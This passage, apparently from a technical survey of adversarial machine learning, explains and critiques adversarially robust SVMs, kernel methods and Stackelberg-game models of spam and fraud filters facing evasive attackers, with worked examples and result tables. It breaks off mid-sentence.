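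The restrained attack takes account of usefulness. A thief with a stolen credit card, in an example from Zhou and colleagues, can keep purchases small enough to look normal but gives up some of the profit. The attacker picks a target xᵗ, such as the average legitimate input, and moves each feature towards it without overshooting:

0 ≤ (xⱼᵗ − xⱼ) δⱼ ≤ C_ξ (1 − C_δ |xⱼᵗ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |xⱼᵗ|)) (xⱼᵗ − xⱼ)².

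Dividing the rule by (xⱼᵗ − xⱼ)² shows that the attacker may cover at most a share C_ξ(1 − C_δ·rⱼ) of the gap between the feature and its target, where rⱼ is the size of the gap relative to the two values. This limit is lower for features far from their targets. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ allows more movement, while a larger C_δ allows less.

In an example with two features that each range from 0 to 1, a classifier with w = (2, 1) and b = −1 gives the malicious input x = (0.6, 0.4) a score of 1.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, so the hinge loss is 0.4.

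- Under a free-range attack with C_f = 0.5, each feature can fall by half its value, so δ = (−0.3, −0.2). The score drops by 0.6 + 0.2 to −0.2, and the loss rises to 1.2.
- Under a restrained attack with target (0.2, 0.4), C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5, the first feature has a gap of 0.4 and r = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The attacker may cover 1 − 0.25 = 75% of the gap, so δ₁ = −0.3. The second feature is already at its target and stays there. The score drops to 0, and the loss rises to 1.

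For the second feature, the long inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 for any value of δ₂. Zhou and his co-authors keep δ₂ at zero only through a separate condition, |δⱼ| ≤ |xⱼᵗ − xⱼ|.

### One convex program instead of two players

For a fixed w, the attacker does best by pushing every feature as far as permitted in the direction that lowers the score. But the learner is still choosing w, and the objective contains w·δ, a product of two unknowns, with w controlled by the learner and δ by the attacker. Zhou et al. remove δ using linear programming duality, as Globerson and Roweis had done for feature deletions.

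Write L and U for the lower and upper free-range bounds on δ for one malicious input. The attacker's damage is the drop in score, −w·δ. Now split w into two non-negative vectors, w = u − v. Since L ≤ δ ≤ U,

−w·δ = v·δ − u·δ ≤ v·U − u·L.

Every such split gives an upper limit on the damage. Putting the positive weights in u and the sizes of the negative weights in v gives the smallest limit, which equals the worst damage. In the worked example, u = (2, 1) and v = (0, 0) give 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, the drop computed above. The split u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0) gives 1.3, a valid but looser limit.

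The learner benefits from a tight limit, so it can choose u and v along with w, and the attacker's maximisation disappears:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i,

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + tᵢ,
- tᵢ ≥ C_f Σⱼ [vᵢⱼ(xⱼᵐᵃˣ − xᵢⱼ) − uᵢⱼ(xⱼᵐⁱⁿ − xᵢⱼ)],
- uᵢ − vᵢ = ½(1 + yᵢ)w, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0.

At the optimum, ξᵢ is the worst-case hinge loss and tᵢ is the damage wherever it affects the loss. The factor ½(1 + yᵢ) equals 1 for malicious examples and 0 for legitimate ones, which the attacker cannot change. The objective is quadratic and convex and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver finds the global minimum. However, the program is large because it has two extra variables for every feature of every example.

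The restrained version changes only the last two constraints. If eᵢⱼ is the right-hand side of the restrained bound, they become tᵢ ≥ Σⱼ eᵢⱼuᵢⱼ and (vᵢⱼ − uᵢⱼ)(xᵢⱼᵗ − xᵢⱼ) = ½(1 + yᵢ)wⱼ. For the first feature of the worked example, e = 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12 and u = 5, so the damage is again 0.6. If moving a feature towards its target would raise the score, the attacker leaves it alone, so the optimal u is zero and the feature adds no damage.

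However, the printed program omits the condition |δⱼ| ≤ |xⱼᵗ − xⱼ|. When a malicious example matches its target in some feature, the left side of the last constraint is zero, which forces wⱼ = 0. For example, if a word never occurs in legitimate training mail and the target is the average legitimate message, a single spam message without that word makes the learner ignore the word, even if it is an excellent sign of spam. An implementation has to restore the missing condition or skip such features.

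### How the adversarial SVM performed

Zhou and colleagues compared their two adversarial SVMs with an ordinary SVM on four datasets. Two were artificial, with two features each, one with well-separated classes and the other with overlapping classes. The third was Spambase, which has 57 features. In each run on Spambase, they trained on a tenth of one half of the emails and tested on the other half. The fourth was a web spam dataset of 350,000 pages with 254 features. They averaged results over 100 runs on the artificial data and 10 on the real data. They also tested a one-class SVM, which did no better than the ordinary SVM under any attack.

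To simulate evasion, they moved each malicious test point part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one,

δ = f_attack (x⁻ − x),

where x⁻ is the legitimate point and f_attack is the strength of the attack. The restrained SVM used the average legitimate point as its target in training. The table gives accuracy at four attack strengths for a selection of settings. The ordinary SVM's accuracy differed by up to 0.022 between the free-range and restrained experiments on the same data, and the table gives one of the two sets of figures.

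| Data and classifier | No attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separated:** ordinary SVM | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
| free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| **Overlapping:** ordinary SVM | 0.930 | 0.856 | 0.714 | 0.574 |
| free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.771 | 0.609 |
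| free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.932 | 0.860 | 0.719 | 0.575 |
| **Spambase:** ordinary SVM | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.761 | 0.686 |
| free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 |
| restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.804 |
| **Web spam:** ordinary SVM | 0.871 | 0.769 | 0.659 | 0.512 |
| free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.591 |
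| restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.641 |

On the separated data, worst-case training helps at a moderate C_f but fails at a high one. At attack strength 0.5, the SVM trained with C_f = 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.996, compared with 0.751 for the ordinary SVM. With C_f = 0.9, accuracy is 0.500 even without an attack, which is what a classifier would get by giving every input the same label. At that setting, the modelled attacker can move malicious points almost anywhere, so the SVM no longer separates the classes. On web spam, C_f = 0.7 and C_f = 0.9 both give 0.606 at every attack strength, again a sign that every input gets the same label.

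At full strength, the attack turns every malicious input into a copy of a legitimate one, so no classifier can tell the two apart. On the artificial data, every method scored 0.500. On web spam, giving every input the same label scored 0.606, the best result, while the ordinary SVM scored 0.428. Accuracy alone is a poor guide here, because a provider would not want a filter that blocks everything. Zhou and his co-authors did not report false positives and false negatives separately.

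The results on Spambase favor robust training. The restrained SVM with C_δ = 0.5 loses one percentage point of accuracy without an attack and gains almost nine at attack strength 0.5. Only the most aggressive settings greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered mail, to 0.836 with C_δ = 0.1 and to 0.824 with C_f = 0.9.

On the overlapping data, the restrained SVM's advantage over the ordinary SVM was less than one percentage point at every strength, for all five values of C_ξ. The likely reason is that these experiments set C_δ = 1, which makes the permitted share of the gap zero whenever a feature and its target have opposite signs. The artificial points lie on both sides of zero, so the modelled attacker often cannot move at all, and multiplying its budget by C_ξ changes nothing. The budget also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. A feature at 0.1 with its target at −0.1 cannot move, but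 if the learner adds 1 to every value, the same feature may cover 90% of the same gap.

In the paper's own web spam results, the restrained SVM was less accurate than the ordinary SVM without an attack at the recommended settings, C_ξ of 0.5 or more, although the paper claims that it loses nothing. Accuracy on unaltered pages was 0.855 with C_ξ = 0.5, 0.841 with 0.7 and 0.822 with 0.9, compared with 0.871 for the ordinary SVM. Only the two mildest settings, 0.1 and 0.3, kept up with the ordinary SVM. C_ξ = 0.5 may still be worth using, since it lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points without an attack and raises it by 11 at attack strength 0.5. The paper's advice to keep C_f at or below 0.3 in the free-range model is harder to defend, because C_f = 0.3 lowered accuracy on unaltered web spam pages from 0.874 to 0.760.

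None of these figures measures performance against an attacker's best response. The simulated attacker ignores the classifier's weights and moves every feature towards a random legitimate point, even where that makes the input look worse. Suppose the malicious input from the worked example moves halfway towards a legitimate point at (0.2, 0.9). The first feature falls by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.25, so the score goes from 0.6 to 0.45. An attacker who knew the weights would lower only the first feature, by the same amount, and reduce the score to 0.2. Zhou and his co-authors made the test attack different from the training attacks to avoid favouring their own method. This makes the comparison with the ordinary SVM fairer, but the accuracies are probably higher than they would be against an informed attacker. Han and Rubinstein's experiments with gradient descent also suggested that results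 against weak attacks can overstate a classifier's security.

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, criticise the adversarial SVM for supporting only linearly separable data and for doing badly when real attacks are stronger or weaker than expected. The first criticism is overstated, because the variables ξᵢ allow violations, as in any soft-margin SVM, and the free-range version with C_f = 0.1 improved accuracy under attack on the overlapping data. But the boundary must be linear, and the collapse at high C_f supports their second criticism. Zhou and co-authors suggest starting from an attack strength that domain experts consider plausible and raising it until performance begins to fall. The learner can also set a separate constant for each feature, such as zero for a feature the attacker cannot change.

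### Moving to kernels

With a kernel, the score is linear in φ(x) but not in x, so the attacker's problem no longer has an easy solution. Wu, Hu and Gu, in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, get round this by letting the attacker move φ(x) directly. They rely on a result of Xu and his co-authors for kernels that depend only on distance, κ(x, z) = g(‖x − z‖) with g decreasing. A change of size at most ε in the input moves φ(x) by at most

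ε′ = √(2g(0) − 2g(ε)).

For a Gaussian kernel with g(r) = exp(−r²), an input budget of 0.5 corresponds to a feature-space budget ε′ of about 0.67. The worst-case hinge loss has the same form as in the linear case, with ε′‖w‖ subtracted from the margin. The guarantee holds for real inputs because the ball around φ(x) contains every point the attacker can reach, as well as points that no real input could produce.

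To train on large datasets, Wu and his co-authors sample a few training examples and a random approximation of the kernel at each step, instead of computing the kernel for every pair of examples. They tested the method on pairs of image classes with four attacks from research on neural networks. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, PGD takes several smaller steps, C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and ZOO uses only the classifier's confidence scores. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for telling cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

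| Attack | Ordinary kernel SVM | Linear adversarial SVM (C_f = 0.1) | Adversarial kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.65 | 73.65 | 75.25 |
| FGSM | 65.10 | 70.00 | 73.95 |
| PGD | 63.32 | 60.39 | 65.95 |
| C&W | 47.30 | 48.82 | 50.55 |
| ZOO | 52.76 | 50.00 | 53.70 |

The gain is large only for FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks, and under C&W the adversarial kernel SVM is about as accurate as random guessing. On the digits 0 and 4, which are much easier to tell apart, it raised accuracy under C&W from 89.42% to 95.00%. It was also far faster than the 2012 linear program, taking about 18 minutes instead of 671 in the test on unaltered photographs.

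In the derivation Wu and colleagues print, the worst-case loss contains −ε′‖w‖ where it should contain +ε′‖w‖, so it describes the change that helps the classifier most. The wrong sign carries over into the rule for updating the classifier, where it weakens the penalty on large weights instead of strengthening it. If the experiments used the printed rule, the gains in the table need another explanation.

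*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) also lets the attacker change φ(x) directly, but for predicting numbers, with a squared loss instead of the hinge loss. It shows that an attacker who can move φ(x) by at most δ can raise the error from |y − f(x)| to |y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖, where ‖f‖ measures the size of f as ‖w‖ does for an SVM. The learner can then train by repeatedly solving a standard regression problem, updating the weights on the examples each time. Finding the worst attack on the input itself is generally intractable.

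Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, return to changes in the input and train against them approximately, using the kernel's derivatives. Their method covers a class of losses that includes the hinge loss, and with two classes the approximate problem is convex. They also tested kernel classifiers without this training. As the attack budget grew, these classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than neural networks with ordinary training, and in some two-class tasks they were ahead by as much as 70 percentage points. On some datasets they came close to networks trained against attacks. Yadav and colleagues also ran attacks that do not use the classifier's gradient, to check that the classifiers were not resisting attacks only because a flat decision function left the attacker without a useful gradient. An earlier study had found SVMs with linear and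 Gaussian kernels easy to evade. Yadav and colleagues report that classifiers with a Gaussian kernel resist attacks when properly tuned, and that those with a Laplacian kernel, which uses plain instead of squared distance, also resist them.

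## When the learner commits first and the attacker responds

The robust SVMs of the previous section guard against an attacker who wants to raise the learner's loss and can make changes within a budget without penalty. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) give the attacker its own cost function, which need not be the opposite of the learner's, and let the learner move first.

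Modelling the learner as moving first suits a deployed filter, because spammers write their message templates to score low with the filters already in use. If the learner instead plans for simultaneous moves, it must assume that the spammer has not tested the filter and that both sides will settle on the same equilibrium. Planning as the leader removes the need for both assumptions, but the learner must still know what the spammer is trying to minimise.

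### The two cost functions

Write ẋᵢ for the version of training message i that its sender would produce after seeing the filter, and let the score be f(x) = w·φ(x). The learner's cost is

Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(f(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²,

and the attacker's cost is

Σᵢ aᵢ ℓₐ(f(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + (r/2n) Σᵢ ‖φ(ẋᵢ) − φ(xᵢ)‖².

The learner has a loss function ℓ and weights cᵢ for how much each of the n messages matters to it. The attacker has its own loss function ℓₐ and weights aᵢ. The learner also incurs a penalty for large classifier weights w, scaled by ρ. The attacker incurs a penalty for moving messages away from their original form, scaled by r, so a small r means it can rewrite messages with little penalty.

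The learner wants the w with the lowest cost after the attacker has responded:

minimise over w the maximum of the learner's cost over all ẋ in R(w),

where R(w) is the set of the attacker's best responses to w. If the attacker has several, the maximum makes the learner plan for the most harmful one. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with a second one, the attacker's, among its constraints. Such problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. General methods exist, but Brückner and Scheffer note that they work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

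### How far the attacker moves each message

Their main theorem covers a special case in which the attacker's problem has a simple solution. The attacker's loss ℓₐ must be convex and continuously differentiable in the score, and φ must be surjective, which means that every point of the feature space corresponds to some message. The attacker can then choose the point φ(ẋᵢ) freely. At the best choice, the derivative of the attacker's cost is zero:

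aᵢ ℓₐ′(f(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) w + (r/n)(φ(ẋᵢ) − φ(xᵢ)) = 0.

The first term points along w, so the shift must too. A sideways move would cost the attacker something without changing the score. The best response is therefore

φ(ẋᵢ) = φ(xᵢ) + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n/r) aᵢ ℓₐ′(f(xᵢ) + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ).

The shift changes the score by τᵢ‖w‖². The learner can put the new score into its own cost function and minimise over w and the τᵢ together, with the equation for each τᵢ as a constraint. Several messages ẋᵢ may be equally good for the attacker, but they all have the same φ(ẋᵢ) and therefore cause the same harm, so the learner's problem no longer needs the inner maximum.

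The resulting problem is generally not convex. Standard solvers can find a candidate local optimum if the learner's loss is twice continuously differentiable and the attacker's three times. The hinge loss is not differentiable where the margin equals 1, so Brückner and Scheffer use the smooth logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), for the learner in their experiments. The method also works with a kernel, but the learner then cannot recover the rewritten messages.

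Surjectivity is a strong condition for text. If a message is a list of yes/no indicators for words, there are only finitely many possible messages, so they cannot fill a continuous space. Applying the theorem to such messages means assuming that the attacker can include a fraction of a word, which is impossible.

### An example with a linear loss

Suppose the attacker's loss is the score, ℓₐ(z) = z. Its derivative is 1, so with aᵢ = 1/n every message has the same shift, τ = −1/r. If r = 2, then τ = −0.5. Suppose also that a spam message scores 3 under a weight vector with ‖w‖² = 5. The sender's response lowers the score by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, to 0.5, and the hinge loss is 0.5.

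If the learner multiplies every weight by 0.6, the original message scores 1.8, and ‖w‖² falls to 0.36 × 5 = 1.8. The attacker's response then lowers the score by only 0.9, to 0.9, so the hinge loss is 0.1. For any factor s, the final score is 3s − 2.5s², which peaks at s = 0.6 and is negative above s = 1.2.

Shrinking the weights would not have this effect against an attacker with a fixed budget. That attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖, which shrinks in proportion to the score, so a message whose score stays above zero at one scale stays above zero at every scale. In the Stackelberg game, larger weights give the sender a reason to move the message further.

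However, multiplying all the weights by 0.6 doesn't change the label of any unaltered message. A sender who sees only whether mail arrives could not tell the two filters apart. Smaller weights are an advantage only if the sender cares about the score itself, for example because a higher score makes delivery less likely.

### Three kinds of attacker

The linear loss is one of three attacker losses that Brückner and Scheffer study. If the attacker has this loss and the learner uses the hinge loss, the game reduces to an SVM with uneven margins, which others had proposed without an attacker in mind. With equal weights aᵢ, spam must score at least 1 + κ to have zero loss, and legitimate mail at most −(1 − κ), where κ = ‖w‖²/r. As r grows, rewriting is penalized too heavily to be worthwhile, κ goes to zero, and the method becomes the ordinary SVM.

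In the example, κ is 2.5 before the weights shrink, so a legitimate message may score as high as 1.5 without loss. In the model, its sender rewrites it too and brings the score down to −1. If the sender leaves the message alone, the filter blocks it. Brückner and Scheffer justify the uneven margins by saying that legitimate mail stays almost unmodified, but with equal weights, both kinds of mail move by the same amount under the linear loss. To avoid this, the learner would have to set aᵢ close to zero for legitimate mail.

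The second attacker has the logistic loss ℓₐ(z) = log(1 + e^z), which is close to zero for low scores, so a sender whose mail already gets through has little reason to change it. Brückner and Scheffer counted the words this modelled sender added and deleted, using the same penalty for rewriting spam and legitimate mail. With r = 4, it added an average of 14.6 words and deleted 17.6 per spam message, but only 1.4 and 1.6 per legitimate one. With r = 64, the averages for spam were 7.1 and 8.7, and legitimate mail did not change.

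The third attacker's loss is the negative of the learner's, ℓₐ = −ℓ, which brings back the worst-case approach. The theorem doesn't apply because ℓ and −ℓ can both be convex only if they are linear. With the hinge loss, the problem becomes a known type of SVM that is trained against the worst transformation of each example.

### Tests on later email

Brückner and Scheffer tested on real mail that arrived after the training mail, whereas Zhou and colleagues, a year later, simulated attacks. Their four collections held 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from public mailing lists with added spam, 108,178 of Brückner and Scheffer's own, and 75,496 from the public TREC 2007 set. They trained every method 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest in each collection, and split the later mail into 20 consecutive parts for testing.

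They measured performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. The table shows in how many of the 80 test parts each Stackelberg method did significantly better or worse than another method. The invariance SVM trains against worst-case rescaling of the features. The simultaneous game is an earlier model by the same two researchers in which both sides move at once.

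| Attacker in the Stackelberg model | Against ordinary SVM | Against logistic regression | Against invariance SVM | Against simultaneous game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 69 better, 6 worse | 57 better, 5 worse | 30 better, 18 worse | 16 better, 14 worse |
| Linear loss | 54 better, 6 worse | 48 better, 6 worse | 23 better, 20 worse | 17 better, 33 worse |
| Worst-case loss | 50 better, 8 worse | 29 better, 0 worse | 10 better, 39 worse | 2 better, 57 worse |

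The results support giving the attacker its own aims. The filter trained for an attacker with a logistic loss beat the one trained for a worst-case attacker in 48 parts and lost in 9. They are much weaker evidence about the order of moves. Brückner and Scheffer point out that the logistic version won more often than it lost against every other method, but its lead over the simultaneous game was only 16 to 14. Against all opponents combined, the simultaneous game had more wins than the logistic version, 288 to 243, and fewer losses, 41 to 62.

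On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, most methods performed about equally well. On the provider's mail, the game models had the greatest advantage when there were few training messages. As the training set grew, their advantage shrank and the extra computing time they needed increased. The game model with the linear loss was the fastest of them.

The test shows that the game models performed better as mail changed, but not that they predicted how senders would respond to these particular weights. No spammer ever faced these filters, so spammers were responding to whatever filters were in use at the time. Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters.

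### Models in which the attacker leads

Earlier Stackelberg models had the attacker move first. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, as well as Liu and Chawla in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning* (2009), had the attacker commit to a way of transforming its inputs and the learner respond by retraining. Brückner and Scheffer object that this makes the learner's task too easy, because if the attacker reveals how future data will differ, the learner only has to train on the transformed data.

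Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, summarise the first of these models and use it instead to judge how well a method holds up in the long run. Each transformation T has a best classifier h_T, trained on the transformed data. The attacker's gain W(T) is its expected profit from the malicious inputs that h_T still misses, and the attacker chooses the T with the highest gain. There is usually no formula for this T, so a program searches for it by simulated annealing. At each step the program tries a nearby T, retrains the classifier and estimates the gain from simulated inputs. It always accepts an improvement. It sometimes accepts a worse T to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on.

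The learner in this model also decides beforehand which features to measure and which learning algorithm to use. Kantarcioglu and Xi illustrate the choice of features with an example in which the classifier can use only one of three. Legitimate inputs have a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on each feature. Malicious inputs have a higher mean and the same standard deviation, and both classes are equally common. The attacker may multiply the values of its inputs by any constant T. For each malicious input the classifier misses, the attacker earns 1 point minus a penalty for each unit by which the value has changed, but never less than 0. Without an attack, the distance between the two means determines the error rates.

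| Mean of malicious inputs | Penalty per unit of change | Error without attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The third feature separates the classes best at first but is the worst choice at equilibrium, because the attacker can change it without penalty. The first carries the highest penalty for manipulation, but its classes overlap too much to begin with. The second is the best of the three, so the learner cannot choose a feature by initial error or penalty alone. Even with no penalty, the attacker cannot make its inputs look exactly like legitimate ones, because multiplying them by a constant that lowers their mean to 1 also shrinks their spread to a quarter.

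This game can have more than one equilibrium. The attacker's payoff is the same at each, but the learner's may differ, so Kantarcioglu and Xi recommend repeating the search and looking at the learner's best and worst results.

### When the attacker has several best responses

The question of what an indifferent sender does also arises when the learner leads. The reporting-desk game relied on the optimistic assumption that such a sender does what the provider prefers, while the pessimistic assumption is that the sender does what harms the provider most. Brückner and Scheffer wrote their problem in the pessimistic form, but under their theorem all of the attacker's best responses harm the learner equally.

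Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the conditions that led to this result. Their attacker writes new messages instead of altering old ones, and chooses how often each word appears. For every message and word, the program draws a random number z between 0 and 1 in advance, and the word appears if z is greater than a threshold β. Since a yes/no outcome has no useful derivative, they replace it with a steep but smooth curve,

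t = ½[tanh(α(z − β)) + 1],

which rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around β. The attacker sets α and β for each word. The learner minimises its loss on the training mail plus its loss on the generated mail, assuming the most harmful of the attacker's best responses.

This attacker can provably have more than one best response. For a single message, replacing α by −α and β by 2z − β gives the same value of t. But both choices produce the same message, so they affect the learner equally.

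In their experiments, the attacker's choice among best responses makes no difference. The attacker's loss is the logistic loss with the labels swapped, so both players' losses depend on a generated message only through its score. With no limit on what it may write, the attacker leaves out every word with a positive weight and includes every word with a negative weight. All its messages then get the lowest possible score, and words with zero weight don't affect the learner's loss. The pessimistic assumption would matter if, for instance, two messages with equal scores could cause the provider different amounts of damage.

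Benfield and colleagues solve the game by looking for a point that satisfies a system of equations. One equation sets the derivative of the learner's cost with respect to w to zero while keeping the generated messages fixed. This raises a further problem, because a leader has to consider how the messages will change when w does. In the example with τ = −0.5, the altered message scored 0.5. A learner who treated that message as fixed would increase the weights to raise its score, although the sender's response makes larger weights worse. Benfield and colleagues note that their first two equations are also the conditions for a kind of Nash equilibrium.

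The derivation of these equations assumes that the attacker's loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest best response. A smooth loss function is flat at an unconstrained minimum, so the assumption can hold there only if all nearby choices are equally good for the attacker. The equations therefore have little support as a description of the Stackelberg solution, though the classifiers they produce may still work well.

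Benfield and colleagues tested these classifiers on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and on about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the 2,000 oldest items in each set, using the 1,000 most common words, and tested on later years. Their measure of performance was

P₄ = 4·TP·TN / [4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)],

where TP and TN count the correct decisions on malicious and legitimate items, and FP and FN count the false alarms and misses. A filter that blocks everything has TN = 0 and therefore scores 0. If 60% of the mail is spam, the same filter has an F-measure of 0.75.

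On the emails, the new model was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better in later years. In every year from 2003, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's model for at least one setting of how many messages the attacker generates. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's model was better at every setting from 2004 to 2006, and the new model was better at every setting from 2012 to 2014. The best results came from letting the attacker generate only 5% or 7.5% as many items as there were malicious ones in the training set. The results also depended heavily on the solver's starting values of β. A provider would have to choose the setting and the starting values before seeing future mail, so the results for the best setting overstate how well it could expect the model to do.

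### Keeping the attack close to a real message

An attacker with no limits on what it writes can produce spam that no longer advertises anything. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) show this in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, using a message that warns of a compromised account and asks the reader to click. They turned the text into a vector with BERT, a language model that places texts of similar meaning close together, and trained a small classifier on it. A paraphrase got past the classifier and gave the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters gave a lower loss, 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would send the random letters.

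Their remedy is to start the attacker from real messages and require each altered message x to stay similar to its original x⁰:

x·x⁰ / (‖x‖‖x⁰‖) ≥ δ.

The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The paraphrase had a similarity of 0.992 and the random letters 0.735, so a threshold of 0.9 allows the first and rules out the second. Brückner and Scheffer's theorem does not apply under this limit, because it requires an unrestricted feature space and measures movement by squared distance.

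The constraint limits a vector's direction but not its length. Doubling a vector leaves the similarity unchanged and doubles the score w·x. If a permitted direction has a negative score, the attacker can keep lowering the score by lengthening the vector, without ever reaching a best response. If every permitted direction has a positive score, the attacker can keep lowering the score by shrinking the vector towards zero, but the similarity is undefined at zero itself. The game as written therefore has a best response only when the lowest score among the permitted directions is exactly zero. Limiting the length too would fix this, but all best responses would still give a message the same score, so the pessimistic assumption would still have no effect.

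In practice the solver starts from real messages and stops when it no longer makes progress, which probably keeps the vectors from becoming too extreme. Benfield and colleagues used the same two sources of data, but took the reviews only up to 2012 and represented each text by 512 numbers from BERT. They let the attacker change 1, 2, 5 or 10 messages, with δ set to 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. With the best settings for each year, the restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both datasets, but it was only slightly better than the unrestricted model. Brückner and Scheffer's model did best on the 2006 emails but hardly improved on logistic regression for the reviews.

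The clearer gain was in consistency. Over 100 random starting points, the restricted model with two messages and δ = 0.999 varied far less than the unrestricted one. Its median yearly P₄ scores also stayed close to those of the ordinary classifier, logistic regression. The distance between the two sets of medians was 0.0137, so they differed by less than 0.014 in any year. The loosest threshold, δ = 0.9, had the lowest median performance throughout.

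### Predicting a number instead of a class

Sellers may also want to influence a predicted price or quality score. With squared errors, the attacker's response has an explicit formula. Suppose the learner predicts p = w·x for an honest input, and the attacker wants the prediction to be z. If the attacker minimises c(w·ẋ − z)² + ‖ẋ − x‖², setting the derivative to zero gives the manipulated prediction

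w·ẋ = (p + c‖w‖²z) / (1 + c‖w‖²).

The manipulated score is a weighted average of the honest score and the target, and it moves closer to the target as ‖w‖ grows. For a wine with an honest score of 6, a target of 0 and c‖w‖² = 0.5, the manipulated score is 6/1.5 = 4. The learner can substitute the formula for this score into its squared error and minimise over w alone, although the resulting problem need not be convex.

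Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, developed a more general method that also works when there is no such formula. It simulates the attacker's search for a best response step by step, then calculates how a small change in w would have changed the result. This calculation includes the attacker's reaction, which the equations of Benfield and colleagues leave out. One version stores every step of the search and works backwards, which is fast but uses a lot of memory. The other updates the derivatives as the search proceeds, which needs little memory but slows down as the number of variables grows. Both versions assume that the attacker has a unique best response.

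They tested the backward version on a public dataset of 4,898 white wines, where the attacker was a competitor trying to lower every quality score to 0. The learner had 11 weights to choose, and the attacker could change about 36,000 numbers. Training took 132 seconds on average on an ordinary laptop processor, and all 20 runs from random starting points converged within 150 steps. As manipulation became easier for the attacker, ordinary regression's error rose, while the Stackelberg model's error stayed almost constant. However, the learner knew the attacker's target and cost function exactly, as in the spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues.

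Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, apply the cosine limit to the same kind of problem. Their example is a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation, but not by so much that the surveyor notices. They used the wine data, which they describe as red, and the prices of 414 houses. They manipulated a tenth of the test items, aiming for values two standard deviations too high. The error was lowest with δ = 0.95 and only one manipulated wine or two manipulated houses in training. With many more, the error rose back to about the level of ordinary regression.

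The cosine limit is weaker here than for classification. If a house has a predicted value of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the owner wants 0.6, the attacker can multiply every feature by 1.5, which keeps the similarity at 1 and raises the prediction to exactly 0.6. As long as the predictions and targets are positive, the learner's error on the manipulated houses is the gap between the target and the true value, whatever the weights. With an exact solution, the learner would therefore have no reason to depart from ordinary regression on the remaining houses. The improvement that Benfield and colleagues measured must come from the approximate solutions at which their solver stops.

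The attacker changes the original features rather than a transformed version of them, so Benfield and colleagues could also see which features changed. Residual sugar changed most for the wines, and distance to the nearest station changed most for the houses. Chlorides, longitude and the date of sale changed little. They conclude that the features that changed little are the most vulnerable, since a small change was enough to fool the predictor. But an attacker who follows the gradient changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that barely changed may be one that the predictor hardly uses.

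## When both sides choose at once: fixed and randomised strategies

In the Stackelberg models, the attacker responds to classifier weights the learner has already fixed. If a provider keeps its weights secret and retrains often, neither side knows the other's current move when it chooses its own. Brückner and colleagues model this as a simultaneous game whose cost functions have the same form as those in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game. As before, cᵢ and aᵢ are the weights the learner and the attacker give to message i, ρ scales the learner's penalty for large classifier weights, and r scales the attacker's penalty for rewriting messages.

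Each player's cost depends on what the other does, so neither can minimise its cost alone. Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if both players choose at the same time, both know the two cost functions and all available moves, each minimises its own cost, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. Whether the last condition holds is a mathematical question, separate from whether real attackers are that well informed and rational.

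### When an equilibrium exists

The game has at least one equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

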